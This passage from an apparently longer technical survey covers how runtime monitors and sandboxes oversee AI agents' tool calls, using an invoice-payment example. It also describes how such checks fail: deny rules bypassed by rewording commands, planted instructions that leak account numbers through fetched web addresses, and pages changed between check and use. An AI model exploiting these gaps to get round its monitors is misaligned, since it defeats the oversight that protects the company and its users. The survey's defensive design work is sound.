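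A monitor can do more if it has the program's possible runs in advance. Suppose a verified plan always calls `record` after a payment, and the agent can't leave the plan. Then even a monitor that can only stop the agent may let the payment through, because the repairing call to `record` will follow unless the system crashes.

### GoEx

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to language-model agents in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed action, though they concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report. Their runtime, GoEx, lets the model's actions run, shows the user the outcome and offers an undo.

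GoEx can undo database changes in two ways. With versioning, it keeps a change provisional until the user accepts or rejects it, then makes it final or restores the old state. The database guarantees that this works, but other users may have to wait in the meantime. With reversal, the change takes effect at once, and GoEx runs an opposite operation if the user objects. The model writes both the opposite operation and a small imitation of the database, which GoEx uses to test the operation in an isolated container. A mistake about how the real database behaves could therefore affect both the operation and its test.

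For web services, GoEx keeps a table of which reversals have worked, so that the model can be wrong "at most once" about each. One such error is acceptable when deleting a file that has a backup, but may not be when making a payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed in it.

Some actions can't be undone, and for these GoEx limits the damage by restricting the agent's credentials. It searches the user's prompt for the name of a service and releases only that service's key. By default this is a plain text match, so "pay Northwind, but don't post it on Slack" would release the key for Slack. The method also can't limit the size of a payment once the agent has the bank's key. The paper describes the design but reports no tests of it.

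Later systems use four designs, which differ in where the payment is while the monitor waits:

| Design | While the monitor waits | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | The payment is a draft in a queue | It deletes the draft |
| Copied environment | The payment exists only in a copy of the accounts | It discards the copy |
| Transaction | The payment is provisional, together with related changes | It cancels all of them |
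| Compensation | The money is at the supplier's bank | The company asks for a refund |

### A payment as a draft

For the September invoice, staging works like this:

```
agent      requests pay(to = inv.account, amount = inv.total, memo = ...)
runtime    stores a draft and replies "queued"
invoice    arrives with account NW-2201 and total 480
monitor    finds NW-2201 in the register and 480 ≤ 500
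runtime    sends the payment
```

If the total comes to 900, the monitor holds the draft and asks the manager for approval. The runtime sends the payment if the manager agrees and deletes the draft otherwise. In both cases the monitor applies the full policy to the real values, so staging needs no residual or proof.

This resembles making `pay` wait for complete arguments, except that the agent gets a reply and continues. The monitor can then take the agent's later calls into account before releasing anything. For example, if the agent has queued two payments of 450 against one invoice for 900, the monitor can check both drafts together.

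The reply must make clear that the payment has not happened, or the agent may tell the clerk that Northwind has been paid. Staging also creates new missing arguments. While the payment is a draft, there is no bank reference, so a call to `record` needs a placeholder for it. The runtime can queue that call too and send both in order, unless the model has to read the bank's response before choosing the next step. If the monitor holds the draft too long, the payment can also miss its due date.

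Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a runtime that decides for each tool whether staging is necessary. A small adapter for the tool declares one of three main classes of effect:

- Reversible effects, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen immediately, and the runtime cancels them if the task fails.
- Bufferable effects, such as changes to local files, wait until the task succeeds.
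- Irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, also wait, and the agent receives an artificial reply that the call is in the queue.

They tested this with messages that should never go out, because the task around them failed, timed out or lost to an alternative plan. Each method faced 500 such cases:

| Method | Messages that went out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
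| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that were supposed to go out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most for a company with many tools, because the protection depends on a declaration that a developer can get wrong. The test covers task failures, not policy violations. Atomix relies on the company to supply a policy check that runs just before release, and Northwind's limit of 500 would go in that check.

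### Running ahead in a copy

The second design gives the agent a real result, but from a copy of the environment. Most research on this design aims to make agents faster. Processors have long executed instructions before it was certain that the program would need them, and *Speculative Actions* (2025) applies this to an agent's calls to models, tools and people. While the agent is waiting or thinking, a faster model guesses the next call and the system starts running it. If the guess was right, the work is already done, and otherwise the system discards it.

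Some systems also guess the results of calls that have not returned. *AOSpec* (2026) combines guesses about the next action with guesses about pending outputs. For Northwind, such a system might assume that the September invoice is for 450, like the one in August, and prepare the payment in a copy of the accounts. When the real total of 480 arrives, it discards the copy. The monitor then has to check the payment again with the real total, because its verdict on the guessed payment doesn't apply to the real one.

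The gains in speed are moderate. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs tools early in copies that store only the changes, and accepts a result only if the state the agent actually reached justifies it. It made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times faster on three benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks. An audit of 4,010 records found no wrongly accepted results, which would put the true error rate below about 0.07% if the records were independent.

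In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts a chain of calls and executes it on a snapshot. If the large model's next call matches the first call in the chain, the system accepts the whole chain and its results. This reduced the time by 18.6% on a customer-service benchmark and by 44.9% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, where the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

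The shortcut complicates monitoring. If the small model has drafted `get_invoice` followed by `pay`, and the large model calls `get_invoice`, the system also accepts the payment, which the large model never called for. A match shows only that the small model predicted one call correctly. The monitor would have to check every accepted step against the policy, as if the agent had just made that call.

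A copy also has to include everything the call affects. A company can copy its files and perhaps its accounting database, but not its bank's systems. *AOSpec* therefore excludes any effect that its sandboxes can't isolate. A copy could at most show how the payment would change the company's books. A dry-run mode, which Patil and colleagues recommend that tool providers offer, would work better, because the bank could report whether it would accept the payment without actually making it.

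### Committing related effects together

A transaction groups actions, such as a payment and its entry in the books, so that either all of them happen or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's transaction as committing only if the run meets the conditions of the task and preserves all its invariants. Otherwise the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

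Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine this with the two previous designs. Their runtime makes changes to files in a private copy of the workspace and puts outgoing actions in a queue. It also records which results each change or message derives from. At the end of the task it checks everything together:

```
commit   only if   the policy permits the changes and messages as a whole
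         and       every outgoing action is still in the queue
         and       the runtime can still undo every local change
```

In Cordon's example, an agent investigating a server failure reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary and prepares a Slack message to the engineers. Each call is normal on its own. Cordon can stop the message because its record connects the message's text to the key.

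Cordon was tested on 45 workflows with a risky effect and stopped all of them before the effect became final. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 too late. The comparison favours Cordon because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, and also wrote their own versions of the other defences. Cordon did no measurable harm on ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, which is better evidence in its favour.

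When the test setup approved every risky transaction, the mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. When it rejected them, the mean fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. These differences would be negligible if a manager took an hour to answer.

In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon's rollback undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task every time. With the version-control program Git, set to restore the files and delete new ones, the agent could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. It could not resume in the other three because Git did not restore the files' permissions.

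Mohammadi and colleagues measured recovery on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover or duplicate effects. Restarting from checkpoints did about the same, at 16 of 30 (53%), while most other methods reached only 0 to 7%. Atomix has an advantage over checkpoints only for effects such as emails, which a restarted agent may send twice.

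Transactions can also handle facts that change during the wait. Suppose a colleague has begun to remove Northwind from the register when the agent looks it up. Atomix records what each transaction has read, and delays the commit until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If the removal goes through in the meantime, Atomix cancels the payment. This protects only against changes that pass through Atomix, so a direct edit to the register could still cause the earlier problem with outdated residuals.

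Missing arguments make this bookkeeping harder, because a payment with an unknown account could affect any account. The adapter then has to declare every record the call might touch and narrow the list once it has the result. A list that is too long makes other work wait unnecessarily. If the list is too short, conflicting changes can get through, as they did in 66 of 200 cases in a test of such lists.

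A commit is least reliable when effects leave the company. Suppose the system crashes after sending 480 to Northwind but before recording the payment. When it restarts, its records don't show whether it should send the payment again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the system sends with the payment so that the bank can recognize and ignore a repeat. If there is no evidence that the first attempt failed, Cordon does not resend the payment and leaves the case for review.

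If the transaction contains two irreversible effects, such as a payment and an email to Northwind, the runtime has to send one before the other, and no key can prevent the second from failing permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only the services could prevent this, by supporting a joint commit, which banks and mail servers generally don't offer. The runtime can, however, send the payment first, since a payment without a confirmation email is much less of a problem than an email confirming a payment nobody received.

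### Refunds and other compensating actions

Compensation is the only one of the four designs that lets the agent have the bank's real answer straight away. The company pays, checks afterwards and asks for the money back if the payment was wrong. Whether this makes sense depends on how much of the money comes back. Take the earlier stakes, with a 2% chance that the payment is forbidden, a loss of 10,000, a benefit of 50 and a cost of 1 for waiting. If the company recovers a share r of each loss, paying at once is worth

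```
0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 10,000 × (1 − r)   =   49 − 200·(1 − r)
```

This is better than refusing if r is above 75.5%, and better than waiting only if r is above 99.5%. Northwind would probably return an accidental overpayment because it wants to keep its customer, but an attacker who has put his own account on the invoice will not return the money. Compensation therefore works worst in the cases the policy is meant to prevent. It is reasonable for honest mistakes with partners the company already trusts.

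Someone also has to specify the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the opposite of each operation, since the model may invent one. The action's parameters matter as much as its name. Patil and colleagues point out that deleting Slack messages reverses sending one only if the agent deletes the right number of them. A refund likewise has to identify the specific payment, or the agent may reverse the wrong one.

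Few agent systems have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of some kind in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the company later discovered that someone had tampered with Northwind's entry in the register, it could use these links to find all the payments that relied on that entry.

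### Ardur's split verdict

Ardur gives two verdicts on calls whose acceptability depends on what they return. Before the call, the verifier decides whether the agent may make it and issues a receipt. After the call returns, the verifier compares the result with conditions that the company declared in advance and signs a second statement linked to the same call. Ardur's example conditions are that outgoing text contains no personal data and that returned content contains no instruction to delete files.

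If the result fails the check, the company's rules determine whether the verifier blocks later calls in the chain, passes the case to a person or ends the session. This approach suits Northwind's `get_invoice` because reading the invoice is harmless enough to permit in advance. Northwind could require the invoice's account to be in the register and its currency to be the euro. If the invoice fails either condition, the verifier blocks `pay`.

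Ardur's treatment of results that arrive as a stream is its most tentative. At present, the verifier gives its second verdict when the stream closes, but by then the agent may have acted on the beginning. A company might instead want to stop the call as soon as personal data appears in the first 10 kilobytes. This condition is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor that checked continuously could stop the stream at the first violation. But a monitor can't check whether the lines of a long invoice add up to its total until the last line arrives, so the runtime would have to withhold the whole result from the agent until then, which gives up the advantage of streaming. Ardur describes a prototype for continuous checks that had not yet been released.

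### What cannot be undone

Deleting a message does not remove what somebody learned by reading it. The same is true of a list of suppliers' account numbers that has reached a competitor. Some physical acts can be reversed, such as shipping a pallet of paper from a warehouse, but others can't, such as cutting a sheet of steel. The monitor has to decide on all of these effects before they leave the queue, and an effect should stay there if the missing value never arrives.

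A call that only reads can also have an irreversible effect. If the agent searches the web for "who owns account NW-2201", it gives the account number to the search company. A planted instruction can also make the agent fetch a page from the attacker's server with the account number in the page's address. The attacker then finds the number in the server's log. The call's arguments leak the number whether or not the agent ever uses the page.

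Starting a call on a guess, before the agent has settled on it, can disclose information. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) starts only calls that it treats as free of side effects, including read-only queries and page fetches, because a wrong guess then changes nothing irreversibly. That is true of the data behind the tool, but the tool's operator still receives the request. If the faster model guesses wrong, the request may disclose something the agent itself would never have sent, and discarding the guess afterwards does not undo the disclosure.

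A monitor can't enforce a ban on leaks exactly. As Schneider explains, whether information flows from one value to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that also prevents leaks, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any messages after it has read a file. The labels from information-flow control allow a less restrictive rule, under which an outside search may contain only data that the search company is permitted to read.

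Staging helps little with outside reads, such as searches. Chen and colleagues include network requests among the effects that can be queued, but a search returns nothing while it is queued, and the agent usually needs the result for its next step. The monitor therefore has to check the arguments of an outside read before dispatch, as it would for a payment.

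## Complete arguments whose effect is still unknown

Checking arguments before dispatch works well when the arguments determine what the call does. `pay(to = "NW-2201", amount = 480)` moves 480 to one account. But suppose the agent also has a tool for running commands on the company's computer, and requests this:

```
run("./pay_open.sh 2026-09")
```

The argument is complete, with no placeholders left to fill, but the monitor can't determine from its text how much money will leave the company or who will get it.

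### When the argument is a program

The argument names a file, and the file contains a short program:

```
for id in $(list_open "$1"); do
    pay_invoice "$id"
done
```

The variable `$1` stands for `2026-09`, the text after the script's name. The nested command in `$( )` outputs the list of invoices to pay. The script pays 480 if Northwind's invoice is the only one open, but it also pays any forged invoice that somebody has added to the list.

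Several kinds of argument have this problem:

| Argument | What its text leaves open |
|---|---|
| A shell command with a variable, wildcard or nested command | The variable's value, the files that match, or the nested command's output |
| The name of a script | Everything in the file |
| Generated code that calls tools | How many calls it makes, and with which arguments |
| A prompt for another model | Whatever that model decides to do |

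### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it could break the policy. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

A payment shows why. Let X be any program that only calculates, and put a forbidden payment after it:

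```
run X
pay(to = <account outside the register>, amount = 480)
```

Suppose a tool call's argument is a complete script that runs a program X and then makes a forbidden payment. The payment happens if and only if X finishes. A perfect checker for forbidden payments could therefore determine, for every X, whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem still leaves a monitor with several options:

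- It can refuse every program that it can't analyse. It then never permits a forbidden payment, but it blocks some harmless programs. This is the "undecided" verdict with a fail-closed default.
- It can accept only programs in a restricted language. Soteria's plans have no cycles, for example, so its checker can go through every path.
- It can watch the program run and stop it just before a forbidden payment, which requires no prediction.

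The theorem hardly matters for `pay_open.sh`. The script is three lines long, and a competent reader can see that it pays every open invoice. But the invoices are stored elsewhere, so even a perfect analysis of the script wouldn't give the monitor the amounts.

### How coding agents match commands

Coding agents often run shell commands, so their makers have had to deal with this problem. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rules that match the text of a command, with `*` standing for any text. For example, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers commands that begin with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

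Claude Code splits a command at operators such as `&&` and `;` before matching it against allow and deny rules. It runs the whole command without asking only if every part is read-only or covered by an allow rule. It blocks the whole command if any part matches a deny rule, even a part nested inside another command or a loop.

When Claude Code can't parse a complete command, it asks the user. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks about some commands that it can parse but whose effect depends on the environment they run in. For example, it asks before changing to a different folder and running Git there, because Git can run programs stored in that folder. The user answering such a prompt has little more information than the parser had.

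OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compares the first few arguments of a command with the prefix in each rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which labels the feature experimental, each rule also specifies whether to allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. A rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule.

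Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a plain chain of commands, without variables, wildcards, redirections, nested commands or control flow. It treats anything more complicated as a single command that starts the shell. It would treat the loop in `pay_open.sh` this way if the loop were written out as a command.

OpenAI calls this handling conservative. That is true of allow rules, since a rule that allows `list_open` won't let the whole loop through. It is less true of forbid rules, because these rules check only the start of a command, and a forbidden command inside an unsplit script is no longer there. A list of blocked accounts likewise fails to match when the account is a placeholder.

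Each of Anthropic's deny rules covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command, but the company says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile because there are often several ways to write the same command. A survey by Rashidi (2026), *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a test of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of weakness.

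In both products, the rules match the command, not the contents of a script it names. If the company allows `./pay_open.sh` by name, the rule still applies after somebody changes the file, so the company should at least prevent the agent from editing it.

### Where the sandbox takes over

Both products use a sandbox for what the rules miss. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a program can reach and which computers it can contact. Variables and nested commands don't affect these limits, because the path is complete by the time a program tries to open a file. A sandbox therefore also checks arguments only once they are complete, but it does so at the operating system level.

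Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a shell tool that isolates both files and the network in this way. The restrictions also cover any programs that a command starts. By default, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, but a specific rule such as "ask before `git push`" still applies.

According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent starts with network access off and can usually touch only the current workspace. Rules then determine which commands may run outside this sandbox. OpenAI's own rules let common harmless commands run there without approval, and block or require review of certain dangerous ones.

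Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Anthropic notes that without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out secret files, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

A sandbox for shell commands does not cover the agent's other tools, so Anthropic warns that its sandboxed shell tool is not sufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. For tools from outside suppliers, Codex relies partly on the tool's own description. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a destructive call always requires approval if that description labels the tool as destructive. This works only if the description is truthful, which Li and colleagues' ACE does not assume.

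A sandbox is also too coarse for payments. `pay_open.sh` has to reach the bank to work, but a sandbox that allows this doesn't keep payments below 500. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test sandboxes and finer rules on a shared benchmark, so there is little evidence about how to divide the work between them.

### Checking the calls inside the program

The company can get finer control by keeping the bank's credentials out of the script. `pay_invoice` would then send a request to the monitor, which would look up the invoice and apply the policy to 480 and NW-2201. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling already works this way when generated code calls one of the developer's own tools. The monitor doesn't have to analyse the program, as long as the sandbox blocks every other route to the bank.

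The monitor decides in the middle of the loop, so if the fourth invoice breaks the policy, the first three payments have already gone out. A company that wants either all the payments to go out or none has to hold them until the end, as Cordon does, or verify the program before running it.

Prompts to another model need similar treatment. Suppose the agent asks a second agent to "settle Northwind's account". The monitor can control which agents the first one may call, and Claude Code has rules for this. But it can't work out the second agent's actions from the prompt, because the same prompt can lead to different calls on different days. So the second agent's calls also have to pass through the monitor, under permissions no broader than the first agent's. The instructions it receives should also keep their labels, since Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack worked by turning database text into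 a trusted instruction.

### Looking at the environment first

A monitor can also learn more about a call by examining the environment before the call runs. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which often refer to files or program modules that don't exist. Of 4,398 recorded runs of one agent, 44% contained at least one such mistake. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three further steps.

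StateMirror works in four stages:

1. It converts the call into a standard form. If the command runs a Python script, it also reads the script from the workspace.
2. It extracts conditions that have to hold, such as "this file exists" or "this module is available".
3. It checks each condition with read-only queries.
4. It reports the conditions that are false, so the agent can correct the call.

None of these stages uses a language model. Shan and colleagues tested the system on 2,508 actions from four coding agents, of which 1,401 were faulty. They compared it with three language models that judged the same actions, and with a simpler version that flagged every condition without checking it:

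| Method | Faulty actions found | Sound actions wrongly flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72.2% | 5.8% | 1.5 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53.5% | 29.8% | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54.2% | 38.6% | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 16.7% | 16.8 s |
| Conditions flagged without checking | 97.9% | 89.9% | 0.75 ms |

StateMirror's warnings were correct 94.0% of the time. The paper's main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of faulty actions found. StateMirror scored 0.817 and the best language model scored 0.604. But the language models are a weak baseline, because more than half of the actions were faulty and a method that flagged every action would have scored about 0.72.

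The results from live use are more convincing. Across 385 programming tasks, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings, 46 of which were followed by the predicted failure. In a separate test on 79 tasks with a detected mistake, blocking the faulty call reduced the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking.

StateMirror tests whether a call can work, not whether the policy permits it. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass. This is reasonable when an error adds a few extra steps, but a monitor for payments would have to block the call.

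With that change, the company could use the same method for `pay_open.sh`. The monitor would read the script, query the list of open invoices and look up the total and account for each. If Northwind's invoice were the only open one, the monitor would have the total, 480, and the account, NW-2201, before any money moved. It would probably fail most often when reading the script, since 288 of StateMirror's 390 misses happened while it was extracting code, commands or file contents, before it had checked anything.

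The queries themselves must also be harmless. Claude Code asks separately before reading a network path, because just looking up the path can contact another computer. Anthropic explains that on Windows this can send that computer the user's credentials.

### When the argument is a reference

Even a harmless query's result can be out of date by the time the script runs, because somebody may have added an invoice to the list. A tool call made without a program can have the same problem if it contains a reference, which is an argument that identifies something without containing it, such as a file path, a link, a record number or a button on a web page. `pay_invoice("NW-2026-09")` refers to an invoice, and somebody can change the invoice after the monitor has checked it. A digest of the call won't reveal the change, because it covers the invoice's number but not its contents.

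Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It is an old problem in operating systems, but agents make it worse because a model may take several seconds between calls. Rashidi describes a related flaw, since fixed, in early versions of Claude Code, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user agreed to trust it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the gap between an agent's calls. They took the AgentDojo benchmark and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as an email or calendar, and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o:

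- Another prompt rewrote the user's request to discourage plans with such a gap. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls, using a list that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- A tool fuser combined two calls into one tool. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

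With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could be due to chance. The result is also hard to reconcile with the others, because 55 vulnerable plans would be 83% of the tasks. The two percentages evidently measure different things, though both count opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks.

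The shorter gap is the clearest improvement. If invoices change at random moments, a gap that is 95% shorter reduces the risk by about 95%. An attacker who can tell when the agent reads the invoice might still be fast enough to change it during the gap.

### Pages that change while the agent thinks

A web page can change even between a single look and the next click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the vulnerability by what an action refers to:

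```
target(action, page at check)  ≠  target(action, page at use)
```

The target is the button or value that the action would affect. They tested ten open-source agents that operate a browser, using nine artificial cases and five real websites, and caused three types of change:

| Change | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription window covers the link the agent meant to click | 7 of 10 |
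| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password lapses before the agent enters it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood the layout changes select an element of the page instead of a position on the screen. If the element disappears, their click usually fails instead of landing on something else. This doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price next to it changes. For example, a payment page could show 480 when the agent reads it and 840 when the agent confirms.

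Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to record changes to the page while the agent is thinking. Just before the agent acts, the system checks the record, and if the page has changed in a relevant way, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on an agent that had failed in all 14 cases. With the check, the agent failed in none of them, even over ten attempts at each. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference.

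This result shows that the system detects changes, but every test included a change, so a system that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. On ordinary pages, where advertisements refresh constantly, the agent may often stop unnecessarily. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that websites keep advertisements away from their main controls.

The check takes less than 0.05 seconds, but it leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. The agent typically thinks for ten seconds, about 77 times as long as the gap. An attacker would also have difficulty timing a change to fall within the gap, because he can't tell when the agent will finish thinking and any earlier change would cancel the action.

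### Closing the gap

The most reliable remedy is for the system that holds the record to check and act in one indivisible step. For Northwind, the accounting system could offer a tool that locks the invoice, compares the total with the limit, pays the invoice, and unlocks it. Combining the two calls on the agent's side is less reliable, because somebody can still change the invoice during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Either way, the model can't read the invoice between the check and the payment, so the tool can enforce a limit of 500 but can't use the model's judgment of whether the invoice looks genuine.

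A version condition leaves the model this opportunity. The accounting system gives every invoice a version number and increases it with each change:

```
pay_invoice("NW-2026-09", if_version = 7)
```

If the invoice has changed since the monitor approved version 7, the accounting system returns an error and the monitor checks the new version. HTTP has a standard header for making a request depend on such a condition. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar check for browsers, which would carry out a click only if the target still matched its description.

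The condition has to include everything the decision relied on. Checking that the invoice is still at version 7 wouldn't detect that the company had removed Northwind from its register, so the call would also need the register's version. The system that checks the versions must also control the payment. A bank without access to the company's invoices can't check their versions, so the accounting system would have to lock the invoice until the bank confirmed the payment.

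If a service supports neither locks nor versions, the monitor can recheck the state just before dispatch. In an example from the UT Austin slides, an agent publishes a quiz. The approval includes a hash of the questions and the condition that no student has attempted the quiz yet. If the questions have changed or a student has attempted the quiz by the time of execution, the program must stop and prepare a new request rather than reuse the old approval.

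Similarly, when Claude Code opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location it approved. This matters for symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An allow rule applies to a link only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

The company can also send the values themselves instead of a reference to the invoice. `pay(to = "NW-2201", amount = 480)` pays 480 even if the invoice changes later, so an attacker gains nothing by editing it then. But the payment also goes out if Northwind withdraws the invoice in the meantime. Sending the values with a version condition protects against both edits and withdrawal.

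### Events a monitor can only observe

Apart from locks, these remedies don't prevent the invoice from changing. They only prevent the payment that would have followed. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this difference into the theory of monitors. They distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A monitor that works by stopping actions can then enforce a rule only if no merely observable event can break it:

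```
if    the run has obeyed the rule so far
and   the next event is one the monitor can only observe
then  the run must still obey the rule after that event
```

This comes on top of Schneider's requirement that the rule be a safety property. For Northwind, the events might divide as follows:

| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The payment leaves the agent | Yes |
| `get_invoice` returns a total of 48,000 | No, once the call is running |
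| The model reads that result | Yes, if results pass through the monitor |
| A colleague edits the invoice or the register | No, and the monitor may not even learn of it |
| The due date passes | No |

Whether the monitor can enforce a rule therefore depends on how the rule is worded. It cannot enforce "Every supplier the company has paid is in the register", because a colleague can break that rule by removing Northwind a week after the payment. It can enforce "No payment goes to an account that is outside the register at that moment", provided its copy of the register is updated after each removal and before the next payment. If its copy is from this morning, it can only ensure that payments go to accounts that were in the register then.

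A monitor can't enforce "pay Northwind by 30 September" by blocking actions, because it can't prevent the deadline from passing, so it would have to make the payment itself.

The monitor can't control what a tool returns, only what the agent does with it. If `get_invoice` returns an account outside the register, the monitor can withhold the result from the model or refuse any payment based on it. The accounting system would have to enforce a rule that the tool must never return such an account.

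Whether the monitor can prevent an event also depends on where it is placed. If `pay_open.sh` has its own bank credentials, the monitor can stop the script from starting, but once the script is running, it can at best detect the payments from the bank statement. If every payment in the loop is a separate tool call, the monitor can still block a payment of 48,000 after allowing Northwind's payment of 480.
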